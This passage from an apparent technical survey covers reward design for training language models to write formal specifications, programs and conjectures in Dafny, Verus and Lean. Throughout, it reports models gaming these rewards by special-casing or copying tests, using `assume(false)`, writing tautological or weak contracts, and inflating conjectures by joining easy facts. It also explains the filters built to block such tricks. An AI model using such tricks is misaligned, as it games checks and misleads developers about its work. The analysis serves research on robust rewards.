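An output that passes every stage normally earns 1, and any other output earns the value of the first stage it fails. The table shows the rewards and the share of each outcome over the whole training of two models, for writing and repairing specifications:

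| Outcome | Reward | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | 0 | 0.30% | 1.70% |
| Special-cases or copies the tests | 0 | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| Returns a faulty specification unchanged | 0 | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Has too few real tests | 0.1 | 0.61% | 0.52% |
| Does not compile | 0.1 | 29.16% | 38.70% |
| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.01% | 18.12% |
| Alters the given tests | 0.1 | 0.96% | 0.68% |
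| Restates an algorithm | 0.1 | 7.67% | 8.46% |
| Gets no verdict from a judge | 0.3 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Fails the judges' overall quality check | 0.4 | 17.18% | 10.95% |
| Passes, but by listing candidate answers | 0.4 | 1.89% | 2.14% |
| Passes every stage | 1 | 24.68% | 17.96% |

Several of these rules block particular shortcuts. The model has to include the tests in its output, so it could add lines such as `#guard true`, which pass without testing anything. A test therefore counts only if it calls something the model defined. The model could also pass by writing a precondition that excludes an awkward test input, but this scores 0 as special-casing.

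Wang and colleagues call a specification that restates an algorithm "tautological". For `Max`, one example is the postcondition that `m` equals `a` if `a >= b` and `b` otherwise. This is correct and rejects every wrong output, but it repeats the program, so proving the program correct requires no insight. Tests cannot detect this fault, so a judge has to.

Such a specification receives a lower reward than one that fails a test, even though it gets further through the stages. Wang and colleagues chose the reward by recalculating the training signal for outputs they had already collected. With a reward of 0.3, specifications that restated an algorithm would have scored above average in groups where no output passed, so training would have encouraged them on hard problems. With 0.1, they scored below average in every group.

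The shortcuts in the table (special-casing, unchanged repairs, altered tests and missing tests) together made up only about 2% of outputs for each model. But these shares come from training with the rules in force, so they don't show how often the models would have taken shortcuts without those rules.

The judges filtered out many more outputs. Among the larger model's outputs that passed the tests without altering them, the judges rejected about 48%, either for restating an algorithm or for poor overall quality. Some of those rejections may have been wrong, but if most were right, a reward based on test results alone would have gone to many poor specifications.

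Two of the authors reviewed 100 accepted outputs and confirmed 90 (a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 94%). All ten errors were in the precondition. On Verina, a separate benchmark of 189 problems with reference specifications, the larger model's single-attempt success rate rose from 7.2% before this training to 84.5%. Verina's scoring does not use the judges from training, so the gain is good evidence that the model learned more than how to pass those judges.

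### Weak contracts that were already in the data

A model can also benefit from weak contracts that it did not write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model Dafny contracts from an existing dataset and trained it to write programs that met them. The reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at the peak.

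Some of those programs did not solve the problem. One task, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the model's program returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program just called `RemainingFarmArea`, a helper function used in the contract that computed the answer.

In both cases, the model did not change the contract. The reward function compared the contract with the original and gave 0 for any change, and it blocked commands that switch verification off. The solver could exploit a weak contract only where the dataset already had one, so cleaning the dataset would prevent this. But a model that writes contracts can keep producing new weak ones, so a developer has to check its output in every round.

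Tan bases this diagnosis on five validation problems whose outputs he logged throughout training, so the share of the reward that came from weak contracts is unknown. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at only 0.247. This drop doesn't show how much of the earlier reward came from weak contracts either, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new run used different sources and a different output format. In a later run, the model could see the verifier's error messages and try again, and its verified pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

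### Trying to satisfy a contract with a trivial program

Returning 0 for the cowbell problem shows that its contract is weak. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) had already used this idea as a filter. The system translates Dafny programs into Verus, and the model writes the contract, the program and the proof together. The model's weights never change, but accepted translations become examples in its prompt for later rounds, so a weak contract that passes the filter can lead the model to write more weak contracts.

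The filter has three parts:

- A list of rules catches known tricks, such as trivial preconditions and `assume(false)`, which makes any program verify.
- A language model compares the translation with the Dafny original.
- An "exploit model" makes 32 attempts to satisfy the contract with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any attempt verifies, the system discards the translation.

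For `Max` with 32-bit integers, the exploit test would catch either condition used alone. A program that always returns the largest possible integer satisfies `m >= a && m >= b`, and a program that returns `a` satisfies `m == a || m == b`. Neither program satisfies both conditions. The test resembles the one-tactic tests for trivial theorems and shares their weakness, since the right program for some problems is trivial. It would probably also miss the contract that covers only non-negative inputs, because no trivial program satisfies it.

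Aggarwal and colleagues ran the system on 100 programs without the filter. The model first used `assume(false)` in a single translation and soon used it in all of them. After they blocked the command, the model used other tricks, including trivial specifications, so blocking one known trick was not enough. The paper gives examples of the later tricks but does not count them.

### Specifications with no original

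*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses no original program. One model, the proposer, writes Verus specifications, and another, the solver, writes programs for them and trains on those that verify. The system removes duplicates and checks that each specification is well formed, but it doesn't check the content, so `ensures true` can pass.

The proposer has little incentive to write empty specifications, however, because it receives no reward and its weights never change. Its prompt contains twelve earlier specifications, three from each of four groups: easy (a pass rate of at least 80%), medium, hard (below 20%) and impossible (never solved). The system then prompts it for equal numbers of new specifications in each group. An empty specification would count as easy, so empty specifications can make up at most a quarter of the examples in the prompt.

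This limits the spread of weak specifications but does not remove them. The labels also control difficulty only loosely. The solver's average pass rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, with wide overlap between the groups.

The invented specifications were still useful. On a separate benchmark of 78 problems, the trained solver succeeded on 25.3% of first attempts, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained only on the starting specifications. Most of the training material therefore can't have been worthless, but Wilf and colleagues do not report how much of it was trivial. They describe formal verification as a training signal that cannot be exploited, which holds for the solver's programs but not for the choice of specifications.

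### Why conjectures have no wrong outputs

SpecRL and AuXSpec can test a contract's content because they get the right answer from a source other than the contract. One runs an existing program and the other uses a reference solution. Changing that answer produces a case that the contract should reject. This works best when each input has only one right answer. If a problem allows several, a good contract may accept an output that the tests count as wrong, so Wang and colleagues excluded such problems from the sources they added for further training.

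Translated mathematics problems with a numerical answer can be checked in a similar way, by putting a wrong answer, like those that AlphaProof tried to refute, into the formal statement. If a prover can prove that statement, the translation is faulty.

An invented conjecture has no separate answer to change. Testing it on particular numbers may show that it is false, but the trivial theorem n² = n² passes every such test, as does the theorem that odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 8. Changing the conclusion doesn't distinguish the two theorems either, because n² = n² + 1 and the claim that odd squares leave remainder 3 are both false.

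## Rewarding conjectures that are hard but provable

An invented conjecture has no source text to check it against, but it can be scored by its pass rate, the fraction of the prover's attempts that succeed. A difficulty target is a reward that peaks at some pass rate below 1 and is zero for conjectures that the prover always or never proves. `True` gets no reward because every attempt succeeds, and a false conjecture gets none because every attempt fails.

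### Four rules compared

Developers favour different pass rates. Dong and Ma's conjecturer trains on conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model invent small Python tasks and solve them. The model earns 1 − p for inventing a task with pass rate p, provided that at least one attempt succeeds. *GAR* applies almost the same rule to theorems. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward for ordinary mathematics questions that peaks at a pass rate of 1/2.

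The table gives the reward at five pass rates. It includes p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt's outcome, for comparison.

| Rule | p = 0 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if 0 < p ≤ 1/4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Dong and Ma |
| 1 − p if p > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | Zhao and colleagues; *GAR* |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 | For comparison |
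| 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | Huang and colleagues |

The rules differ most on a conjecture that the prover proves once in 32 attempts. The first two give it nearly the full reward, and the other two give it very little. A high reward makes sense because a rare success is more likely to contain something the prover does not yet do reliably. But a conjecture with a pass rate of 1/2 yields about 16 accepted proofs from the same 32 attempts, which gives the prover much more to learn from and favors the other two rules. Comparing the systems' results wouldn't show which rule is better, since they train different models on different tasks.

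The zero reward at p = 0 is also more ambiguous for theorems than for Python tasks. Zhao and colleagues run each program to get the right answer, so even a task that the solver never solves has a solution. A conjecture with no accepted proof may be false or too hard, and it gets zero reward either way.

### The number of attempts moves the peak

On paper, 1 − p is largest just above zero, right next to the pass rates that earn nothing. In practice, a conjecture with a very low true pass rate usually shows no success at all. With n independent attempts and a true pass rate of p, the average reward is

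$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

The first term is the average of 1 minus the measured pass rate. The second removes the cases in which every attempt fails, which would otherwise have earned 1. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at

$$p = 1 - n^{-1/(n-1)},$$

which is about 26% for 8 attempts, 17% for 16 and 11% for 32. Two developers who use the same formula with different numbers of attempts are therefore asking for conjectures of different difficulty.

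### When agreement replaces proof

R-Zero estimates a question's pass rate without a proof assistant. One model, the Challenger, writes a mathematics question, and another, the Solver, answers it ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the pass rate is the share of answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match, whether or not they are right. A question with two reasonable readings could split the answers evenly and receive the full reward. A proof assistant removes this problem because it checks each proof instead of relying on agreement between answers.

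Training the Challenger helped at first. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training. Training the Solver on questions from an untrained Challenger raised this to 45.0%, and training both models raised it to 49.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 48.6%, 52.1% and 53.7%, so training the Challenger added much less. The reward also penalizes near-repeats, so not all of the gain comes from the difficulty target.

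Accuracy improved at first, but after several rounds it fell for every model size tested. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds.

### Minimo: learning from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an earlier system that learned to state and prove theorems without any human mathematics beyond the axioms. Minimo works from the axioms of one field at a time, written in Peano, a small proof assistant whose logic is roughly a subset of Lean's. A single language model, with about 8.45 million parameters and random starting weights, proposes conjectures, chooses proof steps and estimates whether an unfinished proof is promising.

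A network with random weights would write gibberish, so a separate program restricts what it can write. At each step, the program determines what type of object must come next and lists the continuations that could produce one, and the network chooses from that list. If the network has begun an equation between natural numbers, for example, it can continue with zero, a variable or a sum, but not with a proposition. Poesia and colleagues discard a conjecture that is still incomplete after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time. Every remaining conjecture is well formed, though most of the early ones are false or too hard.

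To look for a proof, Minimo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of steps and spends more effort on those the network rates highly. Each search can expand up to 1,000 positions. If it finds a proof, Minimo measures the conjecture's difficulty by how unlikely that proof was under the network's current choices:

$$\log \pi(\text{proof}) = \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

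where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of choosing step $a_i$ in position $s_i$. A lower value means a harder conjecture. This measure needs only one proof, whereas a pass rate needs many attempts, and it tracks how long the search takes.

Minimo then labels the 10% of proved conjectures with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial", and the rest "easy". The network trains on the conjectures together with their labels, and in the next round the program prompts it for hard ones. The conjecturer gets no numerical reward, but prompting for hard conjectures serves the same purpose.

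### Learning from failed searches

At first, Minimo proved only about 10–20% of its conjectures, which left little to train on. Poesia and colleagues used hindsight relabelling to get training data from the failed searches too. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo treats the derived statement as a new theorem, removes the steps its proof does not need, and trains on both the statement and the proof. A single search can yield hundreds of these theorems. Minimo keeps only statements it has not seen before, because otherwise facts such as 0 = 0 would fill the training set.

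Without relabelling, the conjectures became easy in all three fields the team tried. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures Minimo proved rose sharply, but mostly because the network attached unnecessary assumptions to trivial conclusions, often 0 = 0. The difficulty labels did not prevent this. One likely reason is that they are relative. If every proved conjecture in a batch is trivial, the hardest 10% still get the label "hard".

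### Minimo's results and its longer conjectures

The three fields were propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers and group theory. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures, and the team ran each setting three times. With relabelling, the conjectures got harder in all three fields: any fixed version of the network assigned lower probabilities to the proofs of later conjectures. Later versions of the network also did better than earlier ones on the same new conjectures, though the gains shrank towards the end.

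The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew longer as well:

| Field | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Theorems chosen by people are a better test of whether Minimo's practice on its own conjectures helped. The team used theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene (the paper's text counts 35, while its appendix lists 30) and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches Lean through arithmetic. Minimo's success rate rose on both sets, although neither was in its training data. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 from the axioms alone. This requires induction on m, and Minimo's proof of the inductive case took 12 steps, compared with 7 in the team's own proof. These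 theorems are elementary, but Minimo could not have memorized them from a textbook, because its network began with random weights.

The conjectures themselves became less like ones a mathematician would write. Early conjectures about groups included e = e, where e is the identity element. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof said that for every element g of the group,

$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))).$$

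Multiplying by e changes nothing, so deleting the unnecessary copies of e from the conclusion leaves e = (g⁻¹)², which is the hypothesis. Minimo needed nine steps to prove the conclusion.

Poesia and colleagues attribute the drift to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo has to start every proof from the axioms, so the easiest way for it to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. Mathematicians can reuse facts they have already proved, so a short statement can rest on a lot of earlier work. Chen and Li cite the drift as a reason to measure how diverse a prover's theorems are as well as how many it can prove.

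The difficulty measure may also have contributed. It scores a proof by its likelihood, so three surprising steps with a probability of 1/8 each get the same score as nine routine steps with a probability of 1/2 each, since both multiply to 1/512. The measure therefore doesn't favour a proof that needs an idea over a longer, routine one.

### GAR: combining two problems into one

*GAR*, whose prover learned to simplify the statements it was given, also trains the model that writes those statements. This model, the fuser, receives two informal problems from a collection of 793,243 and combines them into a single harder one. An autoformalizer translates the result into Lean, and the prover makes 16 attempts at it. The fuser's reward is

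$$(1-p)(1-m),$$

or 0 if no attempt succeeds. Here m is the share of attempts in which the prover altered the statement. A theorem with a pass rate of 1/4 earns 0.75 if the prover always leaves it alone, but only 0.375 if the prover alters it in half of its attempts.

The new statements became harder. On 50 statements sampled in each round, the original prover's average pass rate fell from 29.2% at the start to 7.7% in the fifth round. The prover that trained along with the fuser still succeeded 21.8% of the time in the fifth round. With samples this small, each figure could be off by several points, but the original prover's decline is probably too large to be due to chance.

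We can't tell from a falling pass rate why the statements became harder. The fuser may have produced problems that need new ideas, or longer combinations of familiar ones. False statements would also lower the average, though at least 21.8% of the fifth-round sample must have been provable. A translation error that makes a statement harder but leaves it provable also gives the fuser a higher reward than a correct translation would.

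The effect on the prover was small. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B improved from 190 to 196 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, with 32 attempts at each. It stayed at 190 when the fuser kept its original weights, and solved 189 when it trained on the existing problems without a fuser. Training the fuser gave the best result, but two training runs could differ by six problems by chance. A second prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, improved from 42 to 48 of the 186 ProofNet problems and from 22 to 24 of the 660 PutnamBench problems.

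### Conjectures that look harder than they are

Every difficulty target relies on a measured pass rate, and a small number of attempts can make an easy conjecture look hard. Suppose the true pass rate is 1/2 and the prover makes eight attempts. The chance of at most two successes is

$$\frac{1 + 8 + 28}{2^8} = \frac{37}{256} \approx 14.5\%.$$

The chance of a measured rate of 1/4 or less is 3.8% with 16 attempts and about 0.35% with the 32 that Dong and Ma use. In nearly all of those cases at least one attempt succeeds, so the measured rate falls inside the window (above 0 and at most 1/4).

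Even a small error rate matters if most conjectures are too easy. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 conjectures, 900 have a true pass rate of 1/2 and 100 have one of 1/8. After eight attempts at each, about 127 of the easier conjectures and 59 of the harder ones fall in the window, so more than two thirds of the selected conjectures are easier than the developer intended. After 32 attempts, the window contains about 3 of the easier conjectures and 97 of the harder ones.

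Retesting the selected conjectures takes fewer attempts than trying every conjecture 32 times. If the prover makes eight fresh attempts at each of the 186 conjectures in the window, and the developer keeps only those that fall in the window again, about 18 of the easier ones and 35 of the harder ones remain. This lowers the share of easier conjectures from 68% to 34% and takes roughly 9,500 attempts in total, instead of 32,000.

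These mistakes do little harm to the prover's training, because a conjecture that it proves half the time is still good practice. They do more harm to the conjecturer's, since it learns to write more conjectures of a kind that was rewarded by luck. A rule without a sharp cutoff is less affected. Under the 1 − p rule, a conjecture with a true pass rate of 1/2 earns close to 0.5 on average, even with eight attempts.

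### Fourteen easy facts joined by "and"

More attempts do not help when the pass rate is accurate but the difficulty is artificial. A conjecturer can take several easy facts and join them into one theorem:

```lean
theorem joined (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) :
    n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 ∧ n ^ 2 + 1 > n ∧ Even (n + 1) := sorry
```

A proof has to establish every part, so a single slip ruins the attempt. If the prover succeeds on each fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, its pass rate on 14 of them together is

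$$0.9^{14} \approx 22.9\%.$$

This is inside the window, although the prover already knows how to prove every part. Other rules reward the same trick with a different number of facts:

| Facts joined | Pass rate | Window (0, 1/4] | 1 − p | 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 48% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 14 | 23% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

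As the prover improves, the conjecturer can respond by adding more facts. Once the prover succeeds on each fact 99% of the time, its pass rate on 14 facts together rises to 87%, and the conjecturer needs 138 facts to bring the rate back below 25%.

The trick may be weaker in practice than the assumption of independence suggests. If the prover tends to fail on different facts in the same attempts, joining the facts lowers the pass rate more slowly, and the conjecturer needs more of them. Practice on long proofs also has some value, since a prover that makes fewer slips will do better on real theorems too, but it learns no new mathematics from them. A developer could catch this version by splitting each conjecture at the "and" signs and testing the parts separately, but this would not catch Minimo's strings of identity elements, which pad a single equation.

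### Choosing what enters the training pool

A difficulty target changes what the conjecturer learns to write, but the developer also has to decide which conjectures the prover trains on, and may use different criteria for that. In *GAR*, a statement with a pass rate of 0.75 earns the fuser a reward of up to 0.25, but the prover never trains on it because the developers exclude statements with pass rates of 0 or above 0.5. In Absolute Zero, every valid task enters the stored pool, even if the model that proposed it received no reward.

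Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the two decisions separately, using Python programs rather than theorems. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as both the proposer, which writes a function and an input, and the solver, which predicts the output. Their gate admits a task to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format gets in.

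They also varied both rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers to the same task. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts, measured against either the true output or an output the proposer had claimed. They ran seven combinations on Python, and again on a tiny language of 15 operations in which every valid expression has exactly one integer value.

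| Gate | Proposer's pass rate based on | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
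| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it collapsed in one of two ways. A solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same answer every time, right or wrong, and within about 200 steps it was getting almost the full reward with almost no correct answers. A solver that had to match the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output could vary between runs, for instance because of the order in which Python prints a set.

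Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was sufficient without the gate. Results in the tiny language narrow this claim. Solvers there that had to match the true output stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, because the language cannot produce an ambiguous task. The gate therefore seems to matter less when the language already rules out invalid tasks. The gains with the gate in the tiny language were also modest, at seven to ten percentage points. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about eight points because it comes from 150 test items.

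The team then let some failing programs through the gate, using agreement as the solver's reward and the proposer's claimed outputs for its pass rate. With 5% of the failing programs let through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%, so a developer who watched only that score would have had little warning.

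Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, against 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. This is odd, because admitting 5% from the first step had done almost no harm. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The proposer's formula that Pu and colleagues tested also differs from all four difficulty targets in that it gives the maximum reward to a task the solver never solves, so it encourages impossible tasks. A rule that gave nothing for such tasks might have done better with the gate off.

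The closest comparison to theorem proving is the tiny language with a solver that has to match the true output. A proof assistant never rewards a prover for agreeing with itself, and it returns the same result each time it checks a proof. The collapse on Python is therefore a poor guide to what a prover would do without a gate, where a false conjecture would mostly waste attempts.

The gate also checks only that a task is valid. A Python function that returns 1 for every input runs without error and gives the same output twice, so the gate admits it. Lean's compiler would accept the conjunction of 14 easy facts, and with a pass rate of 23%, it would enter the training pool under either Dong and Ma's window or *GAR*'s limit of 0.5.

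## Filters for novelty, relevance and elegance

A prover can have the same 23% pass rate on a conjecture that needs a new idea and on fourteen easy facts joined by "and". To tell such cases apart, developers add filters that examine the statement itself as well as the prover's record on it. The problem is older than language models. Davila's *The Optimist* (2024) recounts that the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that printed theorems of logic, and within a few hours it had printed so many that he did not try to analyse them.

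### A new bound has to beat the old ones

Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, makes conjectures about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges that join some of them. One property of a graph is its independence number α, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Graffiti looks for upper bounds on α in terms of other quantities. Without a filter, it could keep producing bounds forever, because adding 1 to a true bound gives another true bound.

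Fajtlowicz's solution was the Dalmatian heuristic, which DeLaVina (2003) dates to the 1990s versions of Graffiti. The program accepts a new bound only if the bound holds for every graph in its database and is strictly lower than all earlier bounds for at least one of those graphs. The code of TxGraffiti, a later program that Davila maintains, compares a new bound only with earlier bounds on the same quantity under the same hypothesis.

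This example applies the rule to a database of four graphs. For each graph, n is the number of vertices, δ is the smallest number of edges at any vertex, and μ is the largest number of edges with no two sharing a vertex.

| Graph | α | n − 1 | n − δ | n − μ | n/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Path on four vertices | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
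| Cycle on five vertices | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

Suppose that α ≤ n − 1 is already on the list. The bound n − δ is lower for the triangle and the cycle, so Graffiti accepts it. The old bound is no longer the lowest for any graph, so Graffiti removes it from the list but stores it in case someone refutes the new one. Next, Graffiti accepts n − μ because it is lower for the path. It rejects n/2 because it is false for the star, and n − δ + 1 because it is never the lowest, although it is true.

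This rule works well against near-duplicates and padding, because a restated bound cannot be strictly lower than the original and extra positive terms only make a bound higher. If the program keeps only bounds that are strictly the lowest for some graph in the database, the list can never have more bounds than the database has graphs.

The rule does not measure difficulty. The bound α ≤ n − δ has a two-line proof, since any vertex in the independent set has at least δ neighbours, all of which must lie outside the set. The test for truth also depends on the database. According to Davila, a successor called Graffiti.pc often used millions of graphs, but its database could still lack small, special graphs that would have refuted a conjecture. *AutoGraphForge* (2026) describes a system that searches for counterexamples, adds them to the data for the next round, and sends the surviving conjectures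 to Lean provers.

Larson and Van Cleemput, in *Automated Conjecturing I*, describe a general-purpose program that uses the same rule. The conjectures must still bound the same quantity, so that one bound can be lower than another on some example. Most Lean theorems can't be ranked this way. For example, the fact that odd squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 8 is neither a tighter nor a looser version of an inequality about real numbers.

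### Rejecting what Lean can already prove

A Lean conjecture can still fail a simpler test of novelty, which is whether it follows at once from something known. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, prompted OpenAI's o3 model to write slight variations on the theorems in 40 files of Mathlib. The model wrote only the statements, and ordinary code copied the variable declarations from the source file. Each conjecture then went through three tests:

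1. Lean must accept the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. `exact?` must fail. It searches the system's earlier conjectures as well as Mathlib.
3. `aesop`, a general-purpose proof-search tactic, must also fail.

The valid and novel conjectures became the source file for the next round, for up to 15 rounds.

| Stage | Conjectures left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 12,289 | |
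| Valid Lean | 10,950 | 1,339 |
| Novel | 4,130 | 6,820 |
| Not proved by `aesop` | 3,776 | 354 |

The novelty test removed 62% of the valid conjectures, while `aesop` removed less than 9% of the rest. Repetition was therefore a much bigger problem than triviality, at least as `aesop` measures it, for a model that had to write slight variations. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a similar system with the same `exact?` test.

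Neither `exact?` nor `aesop` can reject a false statement, because each rejects only what it proves. Inflated statements also have a good chance of passing. `exact?` searches for a single result that proves the statement, so it would probably fail to reject a conjunction of two known theorems, and `aesop` would reject the conjunction only if it could prove every part.

Onda and colleagues published some of the theorems that came out of the pipeline with proofs, and a few of them are nearly trivial. One states that if two sets A and B are "preopen", a weaker condition in topology than being open, then the interior of A ∪ B lies inside the interior of its closure. This is true of any two sets, because every set lies inside its closure, so the hypotheses about A and B are unnecessary. Minimo's conjecturer similarly attached unnecessary assumptions to 0 = 0. A test that deletes each hypothesis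 in turn and tries the proof again would detect the unnecessary hypotheses in both cases.

Onda and colleagues also trained a prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 192 of their conjectures about topology. For this training they kept conjectures that `aesop` could prove, because they wanted more data. Before training, the prover proved 47 of the 192 with 128 attempts at each. After 34 passes of training, with 121 more conjectures added for the last 24 passes, it proved 50. The other 142 may be false or too hard.

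The share of successful attempts rose much more, from 9.3% to 21.6%. Training mostly made the prover more reliable on theorems it could already prove. On 14 conjectures about a related concept that it had not trained on, this share rose only from 26.0% to 29.9%, and the number proved stayed at nine.

### How STP prompts its conjecturer

Dong and Ma combine their pass-rate window with filters for relevance and elegance. They first control what the conjecturer sees by giving it a proved theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller theorem that the proof uses). The lemma points the conjecturer towards one idea in the proof.

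The model first learns this format from human-written proof libraries. Dong and Ma take a lemma and two later theorems from the same file, where the proofs of both theorems use the lemma. The model receives the lemma and the earlier theorem with its proof, and learns to write the later theorem. During self-play, half of the proofs also yield an input in which the lemma is `True`, so that the lemma doesn't restrict what the conjecturer writes.

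Some lemmas appear very often. For example, `sq_nonneg`, the fact that a square is never negative, helps prove many inequalities. Dong and Ma therefore cap the number of inputs that can contain any one lemma at a tenth of the number of proofs in the collection. They also include each pairing of a theorem with a lemma only once, even if the prover has found several proofs of the theorem.

The program randomly samples the conjecturer's statements, taking no more than the number of unproved LeanWorkbook statements. The prover makes 32 attempts at each sampled conjecture and each unproved statement, so conjectures take up at most half of its attempts.

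### Which conjectures it learns from

A conjecture enters the conjecturer's training set only if it meets three conditions:

- Its pass rate is inside the window, so between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded.
- An accepted proof of the conjecture uses the lemma from the input.
- The conjecture is not among the 20% with the lowest score for elegance, which compares the length of its proof with the length of its statement.

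The prover learns from a wider range of statements, training on accepted proofs of any statement with a pass rate below 1/2. In the Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma also discard a conjecture if a quick automatic check finds it equivalent to the input theorem.

The lemma condition keeps the conjecture close to its starting idea. If the lemma is `sq_nonneg` and the conjecturer writes a divisibility problem whose proof never mentions squares, the problem doesn't count, even if it is good. But a conjecturer can meet the condition with one clause that needs the lemma, even if the rest of the statement has nothing to do with it.

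The elegance score is meant to discourage this. For a conjecture c it is

$$E(c) = \frac{\text{length of the shortest accepted proof of } c}{\text{length of } c}.$$

A statement of 60 characters with a proof of 180 characters scores 3. If the conjecturer adds 120 characters of alternatives that the proof can ignore, as in `odd_sq_inflated`, the score drops to about 1, so the filter works well against this kind of padding.

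The filter is much less effective against a conjunction in which every part needs its own proof. A conjunction of fourteen such statements has 840 characters and its proof has 2,520, so the ratio of proof length to statement length is still 3. The conjunction of fourteen easy facts, which already fits the pass-rate window, would probably pass this filter too.

Padded statements do occur in STP. To illustrate the conjecturer's output format, Dong and Ma print a conjecture about positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. It claims both

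$$\frac{a}{a^2}+\frac{b}{b^2}+\frac{c}{c^2}\ge\frac34 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}\ge\frac34.$$

All three denominators in the second part equal 1, so it reduces to the statement that 3 is at least 3/4. In the first part, a/a² equals 1/a, which is greater than 1 because a is less than 1, so that sum is greater than 3. Dong and Ma do not give this conjecture's pass rate or say whether it survived the filters.

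Weak statements also lasted until the end of training. Dong and Ma chose three examples from the final round to show the quality of the conjectures. One says that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, although the remainder is always 0. They point out that the inequality is not tight and the conjecture is somewhat unusual, but think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. Another of the three is a natural generalization that replaces a specific number in an infinite series with a variable.

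### A cut that moves with the population

The elegance filter always removes a fifth of the conjectures that reach it, so its threshold depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose ten conjectures have these scores:

0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5

The filter removes the first two. Now suppose the conjecturer learns to double the length of every statement with material that the proofs ignore. Every score halves:

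0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5

The filter again removes the first two conjectures and keeps the one that scores 0.6, although a score of 0.8 was too low to pass in the earlier batch. Because the filter compares conjectures within a batch, it does not discourage inflation if every conjecture is inflated equally. Minimo's difficulty labels were also relative and had the same weakness.

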